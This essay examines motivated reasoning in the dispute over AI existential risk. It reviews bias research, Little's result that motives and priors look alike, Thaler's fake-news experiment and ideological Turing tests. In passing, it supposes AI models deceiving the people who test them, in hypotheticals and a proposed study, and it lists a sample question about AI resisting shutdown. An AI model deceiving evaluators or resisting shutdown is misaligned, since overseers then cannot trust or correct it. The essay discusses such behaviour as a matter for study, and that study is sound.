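# Checking one's own motivated reasoning about AI risk

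## Motivated reasoning about AI risk and the checks proposed for it

Motivated reasoning is the unconscious habit of judging evidence and arguments by whether they lead to a conclusion one wants. Accusations of it are common in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent collapse. The concerned, who give that outcome a high probability, suspect the skeptics, who give it a low one, of protecting their salaries or their hopes. The skeptics suspect the concerned of enjoying the role of prophet.

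Even people who take AI risk seriously disagree widely about how likely disaster is. Seth Herd (2026), in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, compares two estimates from 2022. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put it at about 5 percent, which he raised to 10 percent a year later. Herd doubts neither man's sincerity, but he thinks that sincere people go on disagreeing largely because of bias, including motivated reasoning. Some of the gap may be honest disagreement in the strict sense, which comes from different starting beliefs or information and not from wanting a conclusion. Partisan readers would call only the man they disagree with biased. A check is any practice people use to look for motivated reasoning in themselves instead of in their opponents.

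### What counts as motivated reasoning

The standard psychological account of motivated reasoning comes from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and distinguishes two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to think longer and use better methods. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the memories and rules most likely to produce it. One person can have both goals at once. According to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), psychologists now usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal outweighs the accuracy goal.

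Kunda thought that people keep a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral onlooker. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university, for example, remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and works out a theory of why her temperament suits academic life. Everything in her case may be true, but she doesn't notice that if she had wanted a different conclusion, she would have remembered different things and perhaps built an equally good case for the opposite view.

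Motivated reasoning differs from lying in that the person believes what he says. An executive who tells a legislature that the product is safe while privately expecting disaster is lying, but one who has talked himself into believing it is safe is not. Some writers extend the term to deliberately one-sided presentations of evidence, but Herd follows the academic usage and excludes them.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor beliefs one already holds, whatever the cause. Motivated reasoning is one cause among several, and some of the others involve no wish at all. In a classic puzzle, people see four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test it. Only about a quarter turn over the even number, although a vowel on its back would refute the rule. People have no stake in whether this rule is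 true, but their attention goes to what it mentions. Herd cites a 2002 experiment in which Dawson and colleagues gave some participants a rule that implied they might die early. About half of those people searched properly for a counterexample, against roughly 15 percent of the others. Wanting the rule to be false improved their reasoning, so a motivated argument can still be a good one.

### Motives on both sides

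Money is usually the first motive mentioned. People who build AI or own shares in AI companies would lose a great deal if those worried about AI risk were right and governments acted on it. A researcher with fifteen years in the field also has a career to defend, and would have to accept that their work had helped endanger everyone if the warnings were right. Hope is a less shameful motive and perhaps a stronger one. Someone with a sick parent would very much like to hear that AI that can cure diseases is coming and is safe.

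Skeptics also list motives that could lead people to believe in AI risk. Belief in a coming catastrophe gives meaning to the work of preventing it, since few other jobs offer a share in saving the species. It also brings status in a community that admires foresight, and Herd points to the appeal of seeing oneself as someone who can face a terrible prospect without flinching. People whose friends share the belief can lose those friends by giving it up. Those who have publicly predicted disaster also have some interest in being right.

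A person's motives do not always match their position on AI risk. Many people who worry about the risk love technology and would be delighted by an argument that everyone could build AI with a clear conscience. AI safety organizations also pay salaries, which can give their staff a financial reason to believe the risk is serious. A skeptical professor with no stake in any company may have a reputation to protect after years of telling journalists that the fear is silly.

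Hutmacher and colleagues suggest looking at how central a belief is to a person's idea of who they are. A coffee drinker who reads that coffee is harmful may resist the news not only because they enjoy coffee, but also because being a coffee drinker has become part of how they see themselves. They add that this account needs more testing. If they are right, the people most at risk of motivated reasoning about AI are those who have built a profession and a circle of friends around a view of it, whichever view that is.

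A motive does not make a belief false, and it is hard to show even that the motive influenced the belief. A person's credence in a claim, the probability they give it, may be high because they want to believe it or because their prior, the credence they held before seeing a given piece of evidence, was already high. The two cases can look the same from outside.

### Why looking inward is a weak check

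The easiest check is to ask oneself whether one believes something because one wants it to be true, but psychologists have good reason to distrust the answer. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias on a scale from 1 to 9. They rated the average American at 6.75 and themselves at 5.31. Students in a second class compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller but remained (5.85 for classmates and 5.05 for themselves).

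The results of a follow-up experiment were harder to explain away. Of 91 students who compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves this way, and were asked whether an objective measure would support their ratings. Only 19 of the 79, or 24 percent, said their ratings were too favorable. Some of the others were no doubt right, but Pronin and colleagues estimated that at most 46 of the 79 could have been, so at least 33 had overrated themselves, compared with the 19 who said they had.

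The second class rated themselves no better than their classmates on procrastination and fear of public speaking, both of which people notice as they happen. Bias is harder to notice because people can inspect the thoughts that come to mind, but not the process that selected them. They look for a bad motive, find none, and conclude that they have seen the matter as it is. They can't look into other people's minds, so they judge others by their behavior, where the bias is easy to see. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, describe this misplaced trust in what people find by looking inward as the introspection illusion. They also repeated the Stanford studies with 969 participants, following plans they had published beforehand, and found a gap of about one standard deviation between how people rated themselves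 and how they rated others.

Expertise does not seem to stop people from seeing themselves as less biased than others. *Biases in ecological research* reports that scientists rated their own studies as much less at risk of bias than other people's. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among beginners.

There is serious doubt about the size of the effect. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found the gap again in 1,057 participants, but its results favored a more mundane explanation for much of it. The usual questionnaire first states that people show a certain bias, then asks about the average person. Cooperative participants take the statement as a hint to rate the average person high, but it doesn't commit them to any view of themselves. That would make people less blind to their own bias than the ratings suggest,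 though it doesn't affect the arithmetic for the 79 students.

Thinking harder may not help either, because motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, as Kahan points out in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*. Herd describes a 2006 study in which Taber and Lodge asked people to set their feelings aside while judging political arguments. Those with the strongest beliefs and the most knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments they disliked, and used most of the extra time to find fault. For each such argument, they wrote down more than six hostile thoughts and an average of about half a thought that improved the other side's case.

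Some people have nonetheless examined their own reasoning in public. One writer, trained in mathematics and computer science, had planned to work on AI safety and then listed reasons to distrust that plan. The writer already had interesting work, good pay and respect, but lacked cosmic significance, which a career in preventing extinction offers. The writer also blamed loose language (a "self-driving" car sounds more like an agent than a "pre-driven" one) and the pull of round, familiar percentages, and ended up much more skeptical. The list is candid, but every item on it counts against the belief the writer was leaving. The writer did not look for reasons why skepticism might be comfortable, and went on to suggest that the chance of AI safety work being effective could be below 10⁻⁵⁰, which leaves almost no room for the possibility of having made a mistake.

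Herd's own post contains a second audit. He noticed that he had put off writing it for fear of doing it badly, and that he sometimes avoids an argument because of how he feels about the people who make it. Many of his beliefs weakened once he began to look. He also admits that he has no idea how often he catches the biases that matter. This is a general problem with the method, because people are judging their own reasoning.

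The writer Julia Galef calls the attitude behind such audits the scout mindset. A scout wants to learn the terrain, while a soldier wants to defend a position already taken. Herd recommends the habit and expects it to weaken but not remove the desire to be right. People can sincerely believe they have the scout mindset when they don't.

### How small biases could multiply

Most laboratory measurements of these biases are modest, around 10 percent. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias for a US intelligence research program before he turned to AI, thinks these figures understate the problem. A person forming a view on AI risk frames the question, selects evidence, evaluates it and later remembers some of it, and each stage affects the next. The people whose judgment this person trusts have gone through the same stages with their own biases.

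To see what that might add up to, he imagines four thinkers and gives each stage of their reasoning a Bayes factor, a number that multiplies the odds. If someone's unbiased credence is 50 percent, their odds are 1 to 1, and a factor of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

| Thinker | Framing | Selecting | Evaluating | Remembering | Same four stages through other people (product) | Total | Adjusted for imperfect correlation | An unbiased 50% becomes |
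|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful debiaser | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical thinker | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 6.60 | 86% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 63.50 | 44.70 | 97% |

The next-to-last column allows for biases that do not all push in the same direction. Herd describes this step as multiplying the total by 0.7, but his figures come from multiplying only the part of the total above 1. He also cuts off decimals, where rounding would give 70, 87 and 98 percent for the last three thinkers, but neither issue changes the overall pattern.

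Herd takes three kinds of input from studies. The 1.9 for selecting evidence comes from a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, who found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favor of material that fit people's existing views. The 1.12 for evaluation is Herd's reading of experiments in which people rated welcome arguments 8 to 16 percent higher than unwelcome ones, and the 1.4 comes from strong partisans in Taber and Lodge's research. The 1.1 for memory has weaker support, since some studies found no effect or the opposite one. Herd acknowledges that the rest is guesswork and calls the framing numbers a wild guess. He assumes that social effects are about as large as individual ones, that a very careful person has about a third of the usual bias, and that the correlation is 0.7.

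Multiplying the odds by only the three study-based numbers for the typical thinker (1.9, 1.12 and 1.1) raises 50 percent to 70, or to 66 with the same correction for correlation. The rest of the rise to 86 percent comes from guesses. Even the study-based numbers rely on generous assumptions about how study results translate into odds. A reader who picks twice as many articles that support their view does not necessarily double the odds, because some articles may repeat others and a sensible reader discounts the repeats. No one has measured the whole chain of effects in one person.

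Framing is the only stage with no usable data, and it may be the most important one for AI risk. Carlsmith lists six things that must all happen for there to be a catastrophe and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a small product. Soares lists several things that must all go right for humanity to survive, so the same reasoning makes survival improbable. Herd reports that he can reconcile the two framings with effort, but that accepting either one as it stands would move his own estimate strongly toward its author's.

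The factor in Herd's table can push in either direction, so the table does not favor either camp. If the evidence, fairly weighed, supports a 10 percent credence in existential catastrophe, then on Herd's numbers a typical thinker who wants to believe in the danger would end up at about 42 percent, and one who wants to dismiss it at a little under 2 percent. Both would have read widely and would feel that they had followed the evidence.

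### The five checks

Telling people to be accurate helps only sometimes. In the experiments that Kunda reviewed, participants who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully and showed less of several biases. In two of those studies, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Expecting to justify their judgments did not reduce some other biases, including the tendency to think after the fact that one had known the answer all along. Kunda's explanation was that wanting to be accurate does not help people who have no better method available. The five practices proposed in the debate over AI risk are attempts to supply such a method.

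In an ideological Turing test, a person writes a defense of a view they reject, and judges try to distinguish it from defenses written by real believers. Someone who has only attacked a caricature of the view should fail. In a public bet, a person whose comfortable view turns out to be wrong loses money and some reputation on a date both parties have agreed to.

The third practice is to write down cruxes and predictions in advance. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Recording beforehand which answer would change one's credence, and by how much, makes it harder to decide later that an unwelcome answer never mattered. In a premortem, a person assumes that a plan or belief has already failed and lists the reasons why. This is still introspection, so the same objections apply, but it explicitly directs the person to look for faults.

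A final check is to keep a scored record of many forecasts about nearer-term AI questions, grading them as the answers come in. The record can show calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70 percent chance, about seven in ten occur. The record also allows comparison with superforecasters, generalists whom researchers selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Herd doubts that superforecasters' skill carries over to the largest questions about AI, because they learned it on shorter-term questions that had answers, and nobody can practice on an event that has never happened.

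## What would separate bias from honest disagreement

People who accuse someone of motivated reasoning usually point to a double standard, in which she accepts any study that suits her and looks for flaws in every study that doesn't. She may do this because she wants the conclusion to be true, but it may also be sensible. Anyone whose bathroom scale showed a gain of forty pounds overnight would doubt the scale, whatever they hoped to weigh. *Reasoning about climate change* argues that when a source contradicts much of what a person knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable. A check that treats every double standard as bias will therefore wrongly label honest people as biased, especially those with strong priors.

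### Two readers of one report

Suppose an unfamiliar research group publishes a report concluding that AI will not cause an existential catastrophe. Two people read it: a skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and a concerned reader who puts it at 80 percent. Neither has a preference about which conclusion is true. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that the group is reliable, meaning that it reaches the right conclusion nine times in ten. If it is unreliable, its conclusions are as likely to be wrong as right.

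For the skeptic, the chance that a reliable group would publish a reassuring report is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for an unreliable group. The report therefore raises the skeptic's trust in the group to 0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.5), or 63 percent. For the concerned reader, that chance is only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 percent, for a reliable group, so trust falls to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or 34 percent.

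Both readers also lower their credence in catastrophe. Averaged over the two kinds of group, a reassuring report has a 30 percent chance of appearing if catastrophe is coming and a 70 percent chance if it isn't. The report therefore multiplies each reader's odds of catastrophe by 3/7, which takes the skeptic from 5 percent to about 2 percent and the concerned reader from 80 percent to 63 percent.

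They are both more reassured, as they should be, but their trust in the group now differs by 29 points. Someone who saw only the trust ratings could accuse either of them of favoring evidence that suits their views. If the group had warned of danger instead, the skeptic's trust would have dropped to 22 percent and the concerned reader's would have risen to 60 percent.

The disagreement also spreads to other subjects. Suppose the same group next reports on a question where both readers start at 50 percent. The skeptic would become 75 percent confident in the group's conclusion, and the concerned reader only 64 percent. After a few years, two honest people could trust quite different sets of experts.

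A third reader does have a motive. The evidence this person has seen supports a credence of 50 percent, but a career in AI safety makes them want to believe in the danger, and that desire multiplies their odds by 4.

| Reader | Credence in catastrophe before | After | Trust in the group before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic, no motive | 5% | 2% | 50% | 63% |
| Concerned, no motive | 80% | 63% | 50% | 34% |
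| Concerned, with a motive (50% without it) | 80% | 63% | 50% | 34% |

The last two rows are identical. The same construction works for a skeptic. Someone whose evidence supports 50 percent, but who divides the odds by 19 out of hope, reports 5 percent and then reacts exactly as the honest skeptic does.

### Why reactions to evidence cannot settle it

The match in the table follows from a general result by the political scientist Andrew Little. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, considers people who want their beliefs to be accurate and also want particular things to be true. A draft note, Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets out the formula. Let qᵢ be the probability that the evidence supports for possibility i, and let vᵢ be how much the person likes believing it. Departing from the evidence has a cost,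 which Little measures with a standard quantity called Kullback-Leibler divergence. The belief that best balances this cost against the pleasure is

pᵢ = qᵢe^(vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ qⱼe^(vⱼ).

The person multiplies each possibility's probability by a number that grows with its appeal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Bayes' rule has the same form, except that the multiplier is how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true. A wish therefore plays the same role in the calculation as a piece of evidence. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, one can also treat the wish as part of the prior.

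Every person with a motive of this kind thus has what Little calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unmotivated reasoner with a different prior who would report the same beliefs after any evidence. If an observer has no independent knowledge of the motives or priors of the concerned and the skeptics, comparing how they respond to news won't show which of them is motivated. Following them for years, or asking about many related beliefs at once, doesn't help either. Little returns to the problem in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025).

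The result also makes it harder for people to clear themselves of bias. A skeptic or a concerned researcher may be able to show that every change in their credence followed Bayes' rule from a stated prior. That would show consistency, but what they wanted to believe could still have shaped the prior. Likewise, nobody could recover the multipliers in Herd's table from a person's final credence.

Bias can sometimes be distinguished from a difference in priors, because Little's equivalence between the two assumes that the appeal of each possibility stays fixed while the evidence comes in. The equivalence can fail if a researcher can change that appeal, or if it changes with what a person has just learned. Little cites experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to opposite sides of a legal dispute or a debate. The two groups came to believe different things, even when they were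 paid to be accurate. Random assignment made their priors the same on average, so different priors can't explain the gap.

### The same problem in climate opinion

In the United States, Democrats tend to believe that human activity is a main cause of climate change, and Republicans are much less likely to. Many researchers attribute the divide to motivated reasoning. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reply that most of the data fit equally well with an account in which both groups want accurate beliefs but find different sources credible. The hidden difference here is in trust, rather than in priors about the question itself, as in Little's argument.

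In an experiment, Bolsen and Druckman showed people a message about the scientific consensus on climate change. Democrats became more convinced that humans cause climate change, and so did Republicans who knew little about the subject, but knowledgeable Republicans did not change their views. They may have been defending their side, or they may have already had little trust in climate scientists, in which case a statement about what those scientists think was weak evidence for them.

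Even someone who moves away from the position a message argues for can be reasoning honestly. Zhou showed Republicans eight messages in favor of government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath point out that someone who thinks a speaker is well informed but has interests opposed to their own may be right to do the opposite of what the speaker advises. A skeptic who hears the head of an AI company warn that its product could end the world might take the warning as advertising and worry less. Someone already concerned about AI might worry more after hearing the same executive promise that the product is safe.

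People can be badly wrong without motivated reasoning. People believe in climate change more on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. In one experiment, a video alleging a climate conspiracy lowered belief in the scientific consensus about equally among liberals and conservatives. Whether someone is right is therefore poor evidence of whether their reasoning was motivated. If AI causes a catastrophe, or plainly doesn't, we will learn which camp was right but not who reasoned honestly.

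Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning is rare. They care whether someone is protecting a conclusion or distrusts the source because the remedies differ. Someone who distrusts a source may respond to evidence from one that meets their standards. For example, a skeptic who discounts warnings about AI from people paid to give them might listen to an engineer who isn't. Someone protecting a conclusion would probably find a reason to discount the engineer too.

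### Comparing people with a calculated answer

A researcher can try to avoid the problem by calculating what an unbiased person with the same prior should believe after seeing the evidence, then treating any difference from that benchmark as a sign of bias. *Bayesian or biased?* used a benchmark of this kind to test whether analytic thinkers are especially good at defending their political side. It found little sign that they are, and people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the benchmark. This weakens the suggestion that careful thought mostly serves motives, at least on the political questions in that study. *Reasoning about climate change* describes a correlation between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias that disappeared once researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs.

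To judge whether someone updated correctly, we need to know their beliefs before and after seeing the evidence, and how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Little and Nunnari (2025) stress the need for this ratio in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set it by using a signal that is right with a known probability, but in arguments about AI risk, people often disagree about it. Suppose a model deceives the people testing it. Some people worried about AI risk would say that this is far more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, while some skeptics would expect it from any imperfect software trained to get high scores. The two groups could agree about the test result and how to apply Bayes' rule and still update by very different amounts.

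Random assignment doesn't automatically solve this. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) warn in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that common experimental treatments change other things along with the motive. For example, telling Democrats that a policy has Republican support may give them a reason to dislike it, but it also gives them information about what the policy probably does. In the conference abstract *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says most scholars now agree that a valid test has to manipulate motives experimentally, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly.

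### Thaler's message with nothing in it

In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), the economist Michael Thaler instead gave people a message from which an unbiased person would learn nothing about its source. He asked participants factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the US rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

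Participants then read a message saying that the answer was greater than their guess, or one saying that it was less. The message came at random from True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which always lied. Participants did not know which, and had to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

Suppose someone guesses 50 and then reads "greater than 50". True News sends that message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50. Her guess meant that she thought these equally likely, so neither this message nor the opposite one tells her which source sent it. If she began by thinking the sources equally likely, she should still think so. The same is true of someone who guesses 80 and gets a message about 80. Prior beliefs about crime don't affect the result because each message refers to the person's own guess.

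Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished, 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks. The main analysis covers 7,902 ratings by 897 of them, leaving out the 90 who rated the two parties equally. The nine political topics included crime, racial discrimination, refugees, climate change and gun laws. Participants also estimated how well they had scored and answered questions on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. More accurate guesses and ratings gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

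Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics when tested separately, and it was larger among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral topics fell in between, which suggests that people both overtrusted welcome messages and undertrusted unwelcome ones. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

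Participants also trusted the lies more than the truth, by 6.0 points. Someone who would like the murder rate to be high has probably guessed too high. Telling that person the rate is "greater than your guess" is then false, but it is also what they want to hear.

A gap of 9.1 points is moderate. If the ratings centered on 50 percent, welcome messages would average about 54.5 and unwelcome ones about 45.5, as if the motive had multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2. If two people start with the same credence and end at 5 and 80 percent, their odds differ by a factor of 76. If the effect in Thaler's experiment accumulated and nothing pulled the two people back together, opposite motives would produce that gap after about a dozen messages. Anyone who has followed AI for a few years has read far more than a dozen articles about it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the effect accumulates,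 because each participant received only one message per question.

### What the experiment can miss

The design tests two assumptions together: that people engage in motivated reasoning, and that Thaler has correctly guessed which answer each party prefers. It also depends on participants reporting their true medians, though Thaler examined misreporting and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the results.

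Little's formula points to a further gap in Thaler's method, which detects motives only when they distort how a person reads a new message. If a person's wish has already shaped her guess and has no additional effect when the message arrives, she will treat the message as uninformative, just as an honest person would. She will then pass the test, even if much of her original belief came from wishful thinking.

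The messages are also artificial. As Little and Nunnari note, news rarely tells readers only that the truth lies above or below their best guess. *Mind over bias how is cognitive control related to politically motivated reasoning?*, a preregistered British study of 504 participants, nonetheless found motivated reasoning in how people rated news on several political and non-political topics.

### What a version for AI risk would need

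Thaler's topics did not include AI. To adapt the method, an experimenter would need questions with known numerical answers that participants could not easily recall. Examples are the share of researchers in a particular survey who gave human extinction at least a 10 percent chance, or the percentage of test runs in which a particular model deceived its evaluators. The experimenter could not ask whether a catastrophe will happen, because nobody would know which messages about it were true.

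The experimenter would also have to know which answers people want, which is much less obvious in this dispute than in party politics. If a concerned researcher learns that models deceive their testers more often than she guessed, the result is bad news about the world, but it also makes her judgment look good. For a skeptic, the same result would be bad news about both. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) uses Thaler's method in reverse, to find out which kinds of questions evoke motives. As its title indicates, a pleasant answer is not enough to cause motivated reasoning. An AI study would probably have to begin the same way instead of assuming that everyone wants the cheerful conclusion.

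The study would not need very many participants. If ratings about AI were as noisy as those in Thaler's experiment, a hundred people answering nine questions each would give a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, small enough to detect a gap of 9 points. One person answering nine questions would have a standard error of about 18 points, too large to detect that gap. She would need to answer around 140 questions for a 9-point gap to be two standard errors from zero. The method could therefore help detect bias among the concerned or the skeptics as groups, but using it to check oneself would be laborious.

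### Changing the order, or the reality, of the evidence

Little and Nunnari looked for a test that works with ordinary political information. They start from the premise that the order in which a rational person learns a set of facts should not affect her conclusion. But a fact that creates a motive may distort her conclusion more if she learns it first, because the motive can then affect how she interprets all the later facts.

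In one study, participants considered real US ballot propositions. They read reasons for or against each one and learned which party's politicians supported it, in varying order. Endorsements from their own party had a large effect, more than twice that of a favorable reason, but the effect was no greater when the endorsement came first. People also rated arguments as more persuasive when they fit their existing views. This could be motivated reasoning, as many earlier researchers would have concluded, but people who sincerely think their party supports better policies would also be expected to rate arguments this way.

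The second study had no party labels. Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading the information and others only afterwards. Among those who learned afterwards, people arguing for the proposition were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. Among those who learned before, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Everyone ended up with the same kinds of information, so the extra gap probably comes from how people read it when they already had a case to make. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing.

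If the finding carries over to AI, we should worry about people who argue about the risk in public, whichever side they take. Someone who has agreed to debate the subject next month, or who writes a newsletter about why the fear is silly, will read each new result with a case to make. Researchers could test this fairly directly by assigning people at random, before or after they read the same material, to argue that AI threatens humanity or that it doesn't, and then comparing the credences they report. Unlike Thaler's method, this would not require anyone to know the true answer.

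Another option is to vary whether people think the evidence is real. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, told one group a fact relevant to a political belief and asked what they now believed. They asked a second group what they would believe if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people changed their views less in response to the real fact, particularly when it was unfavorable to them. The comparison would be easy to repeat with a test result about AI. A difference could still have an honest explanation, because a person can doubt a reported fact but is asked to assume a hypothetical one is true.

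### Four questions to ask of any check

If an observer sees only people's credences and how they change with the news, Little's result applies, and a check based on that information cannot identify a motive. It may still reveal other problems, such as overconfidence or ignorance of the other side's arguments, though an honest person can have either fault.

It also matters whether the check holds priors fixed. Thaler held them fixed by building each message around the participant's own guess, and Little and Nunnari did so by assigning sides at random. Comparing how a concerned person and a skeptic react to the same article does not hold priors fixed.

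One test is whether anyone has measured the motive or varied it. Thaler measured party preference on a scale from 0 to 100, and Little and Nunnari created a motive by giving people a side to argue. In the dispute over AI, people more often infer the motive from the belief they are trying to explain. For example, they say that a researcher must want to believe in doom because he believes in it, or that an engineer must be protecting her salary because she doesn't believe in it.

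Finally, the answer has to arrive in time to be useful. Thaler's participants learned the correct answers before they left the study. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to score the forecasts of it, and a year without one doesn't rule out a later one. A check on beliefs about AI risk therefore has to use a question that will be settled sooner, and people have to agree beforehand on what its answer would imply about the larger one.

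## Ideological Turing tests on AI doom

With an ideological Turing test, judges can find out in an afternoon whether an AI skeptic can pass for someone who fears AI, or the reverse, without waiting to see what AI does. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a post on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this, but saw that it could be tested. He adapted the original Turing test, in which a computer tries to convince a human judge that it is human, by having people try to convince their opponents that they are on the same side.

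Caplan proposed joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same in a room with five libertarians, facing libertarian readers. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom".

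### How many votes expose an impostor

To try this on AI risk, we could put one skeptic in a group with five concerned people. Caplan wanted to compare people from the same field, so all six might be machine learning researchers. They answer the same written questions, such as why an AI system might resist being switched off, or what discovery would make them worry less. Thirty concerned judges read the answers without knowing who wrote them, and each names the person they think is pretending.

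If the skeptic's answers give nothing away, each judge has a one in six chance of picking the skeptic, who should get about five votes. A skeptic who gets five or six has passed. Ten or more would happen by luck only about 2 percent of the time, so a skeptic who gets that many has probably given something away.

Thirty judges can still miss a fairly poor impostor. If the skeptic's answers are bad enough to double each judge's chance of picking the skeptic, from one in six to one in three, the skeptic would get nine votes or fewer, and so go undetected, about 43 percent of the time. With 120 judges and a similarly strict cutoff, that would happen only 1 or 2 percent of the time.

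The impostor's result has to be compared with the real believers' results, because judges will suspect some real believers too. If seven judges vote that the skeptic is the impostor and eleven vote for a concerned researcher with unusual opinions, they found the researcher less convincing than the skeptic. In another version of the test, judges see one answer at a time and call it real or fake. The pass mark is then the rate at which judges accept genuine answers, not the 50 percent expected from guessing. If judges accept 70 percent of the genuine answers, an impostor whom 60 percent of them accept has fooled most of the judges but still done worse than real believers did on average.

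The judges also must not know who wrote the answers. Soon after Caplan's proposal, a libertarian blogger tried to write like a liberal, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he partly blamed the setup, because his readers knew he was a libertarian and were suspicious. They may have been right about his essay, but they couldn't tell whether they would have recognized him as a libertarian without already knowing it.

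### Reproducing a view or improving it

People who want to be fair to an opponent often steelman, which means answering the best form of the opponent's argument, even if the opponent never made it. *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) argues that steelmanning is occasionally useful, but that people who disagree should mostly try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, because inventing a better belief for someone doesn't show what they actually believe. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, who has found that steelmanned versions of his arguments rarely resemble his views. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, who thinks a steelman is usually weaker than the argument it replaces.

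A skeptic who finds talk of extinction silly might steelman it as a worry about criminals using chatbots, and then explain how the police could cope. A concerned person might restate a skeptic's doubt that AI systems will ever pursue their own goals as the claim that we have a few decades left to prepare, which already concedes most of the concerned view. Each replaces the opponent's position with one closer to their own. Someone with a motive can do this without noticing, and will tend to choose a replacement they know how to answer.

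Zack Davis defends steelmanning in a reply to Bensinger, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Steelmanning suits a person who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, because they need the best arguments, whoever holds them. The ideological Turing test is more useful for checking whether they have been attacking a caricature, which requires the arguments their opponents would recognize, including the bad ones.

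Bensinger cares whether someone can state the substance of a view, not whether they can copy its jargon. A blind vote doesn't separate the two very well. A skeptical economist could understand the case for AI risk perfectly, and voters could still identify her as a skeptic because she never uses its proponents' slang.

### Tests in other disputes

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, ran an experiment close to Caplan's design and published it in Experimental History as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a randomly assigned party, so half the writers had to pretend. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for correctly guessing which were genuine.

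Democratic readers did no better than chance at telling real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republican readers did no better at telling real Republicans from Democrats pretending to be Republicans. A statistical model sorted the statements correctly about 70 percent of the time, so the statements did differ in ways the readers missed. Readers also called too many statements real, so fooling a majority of them would not have been much of an achievement by itself.

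The writers predicted what share of readers would believe them, and Experimental History reports no correlation between those predictions and the results. A concerned or skeptical person who feels sure they can state the other side's case should therefore have judges test their attempt before relying on that feeling.

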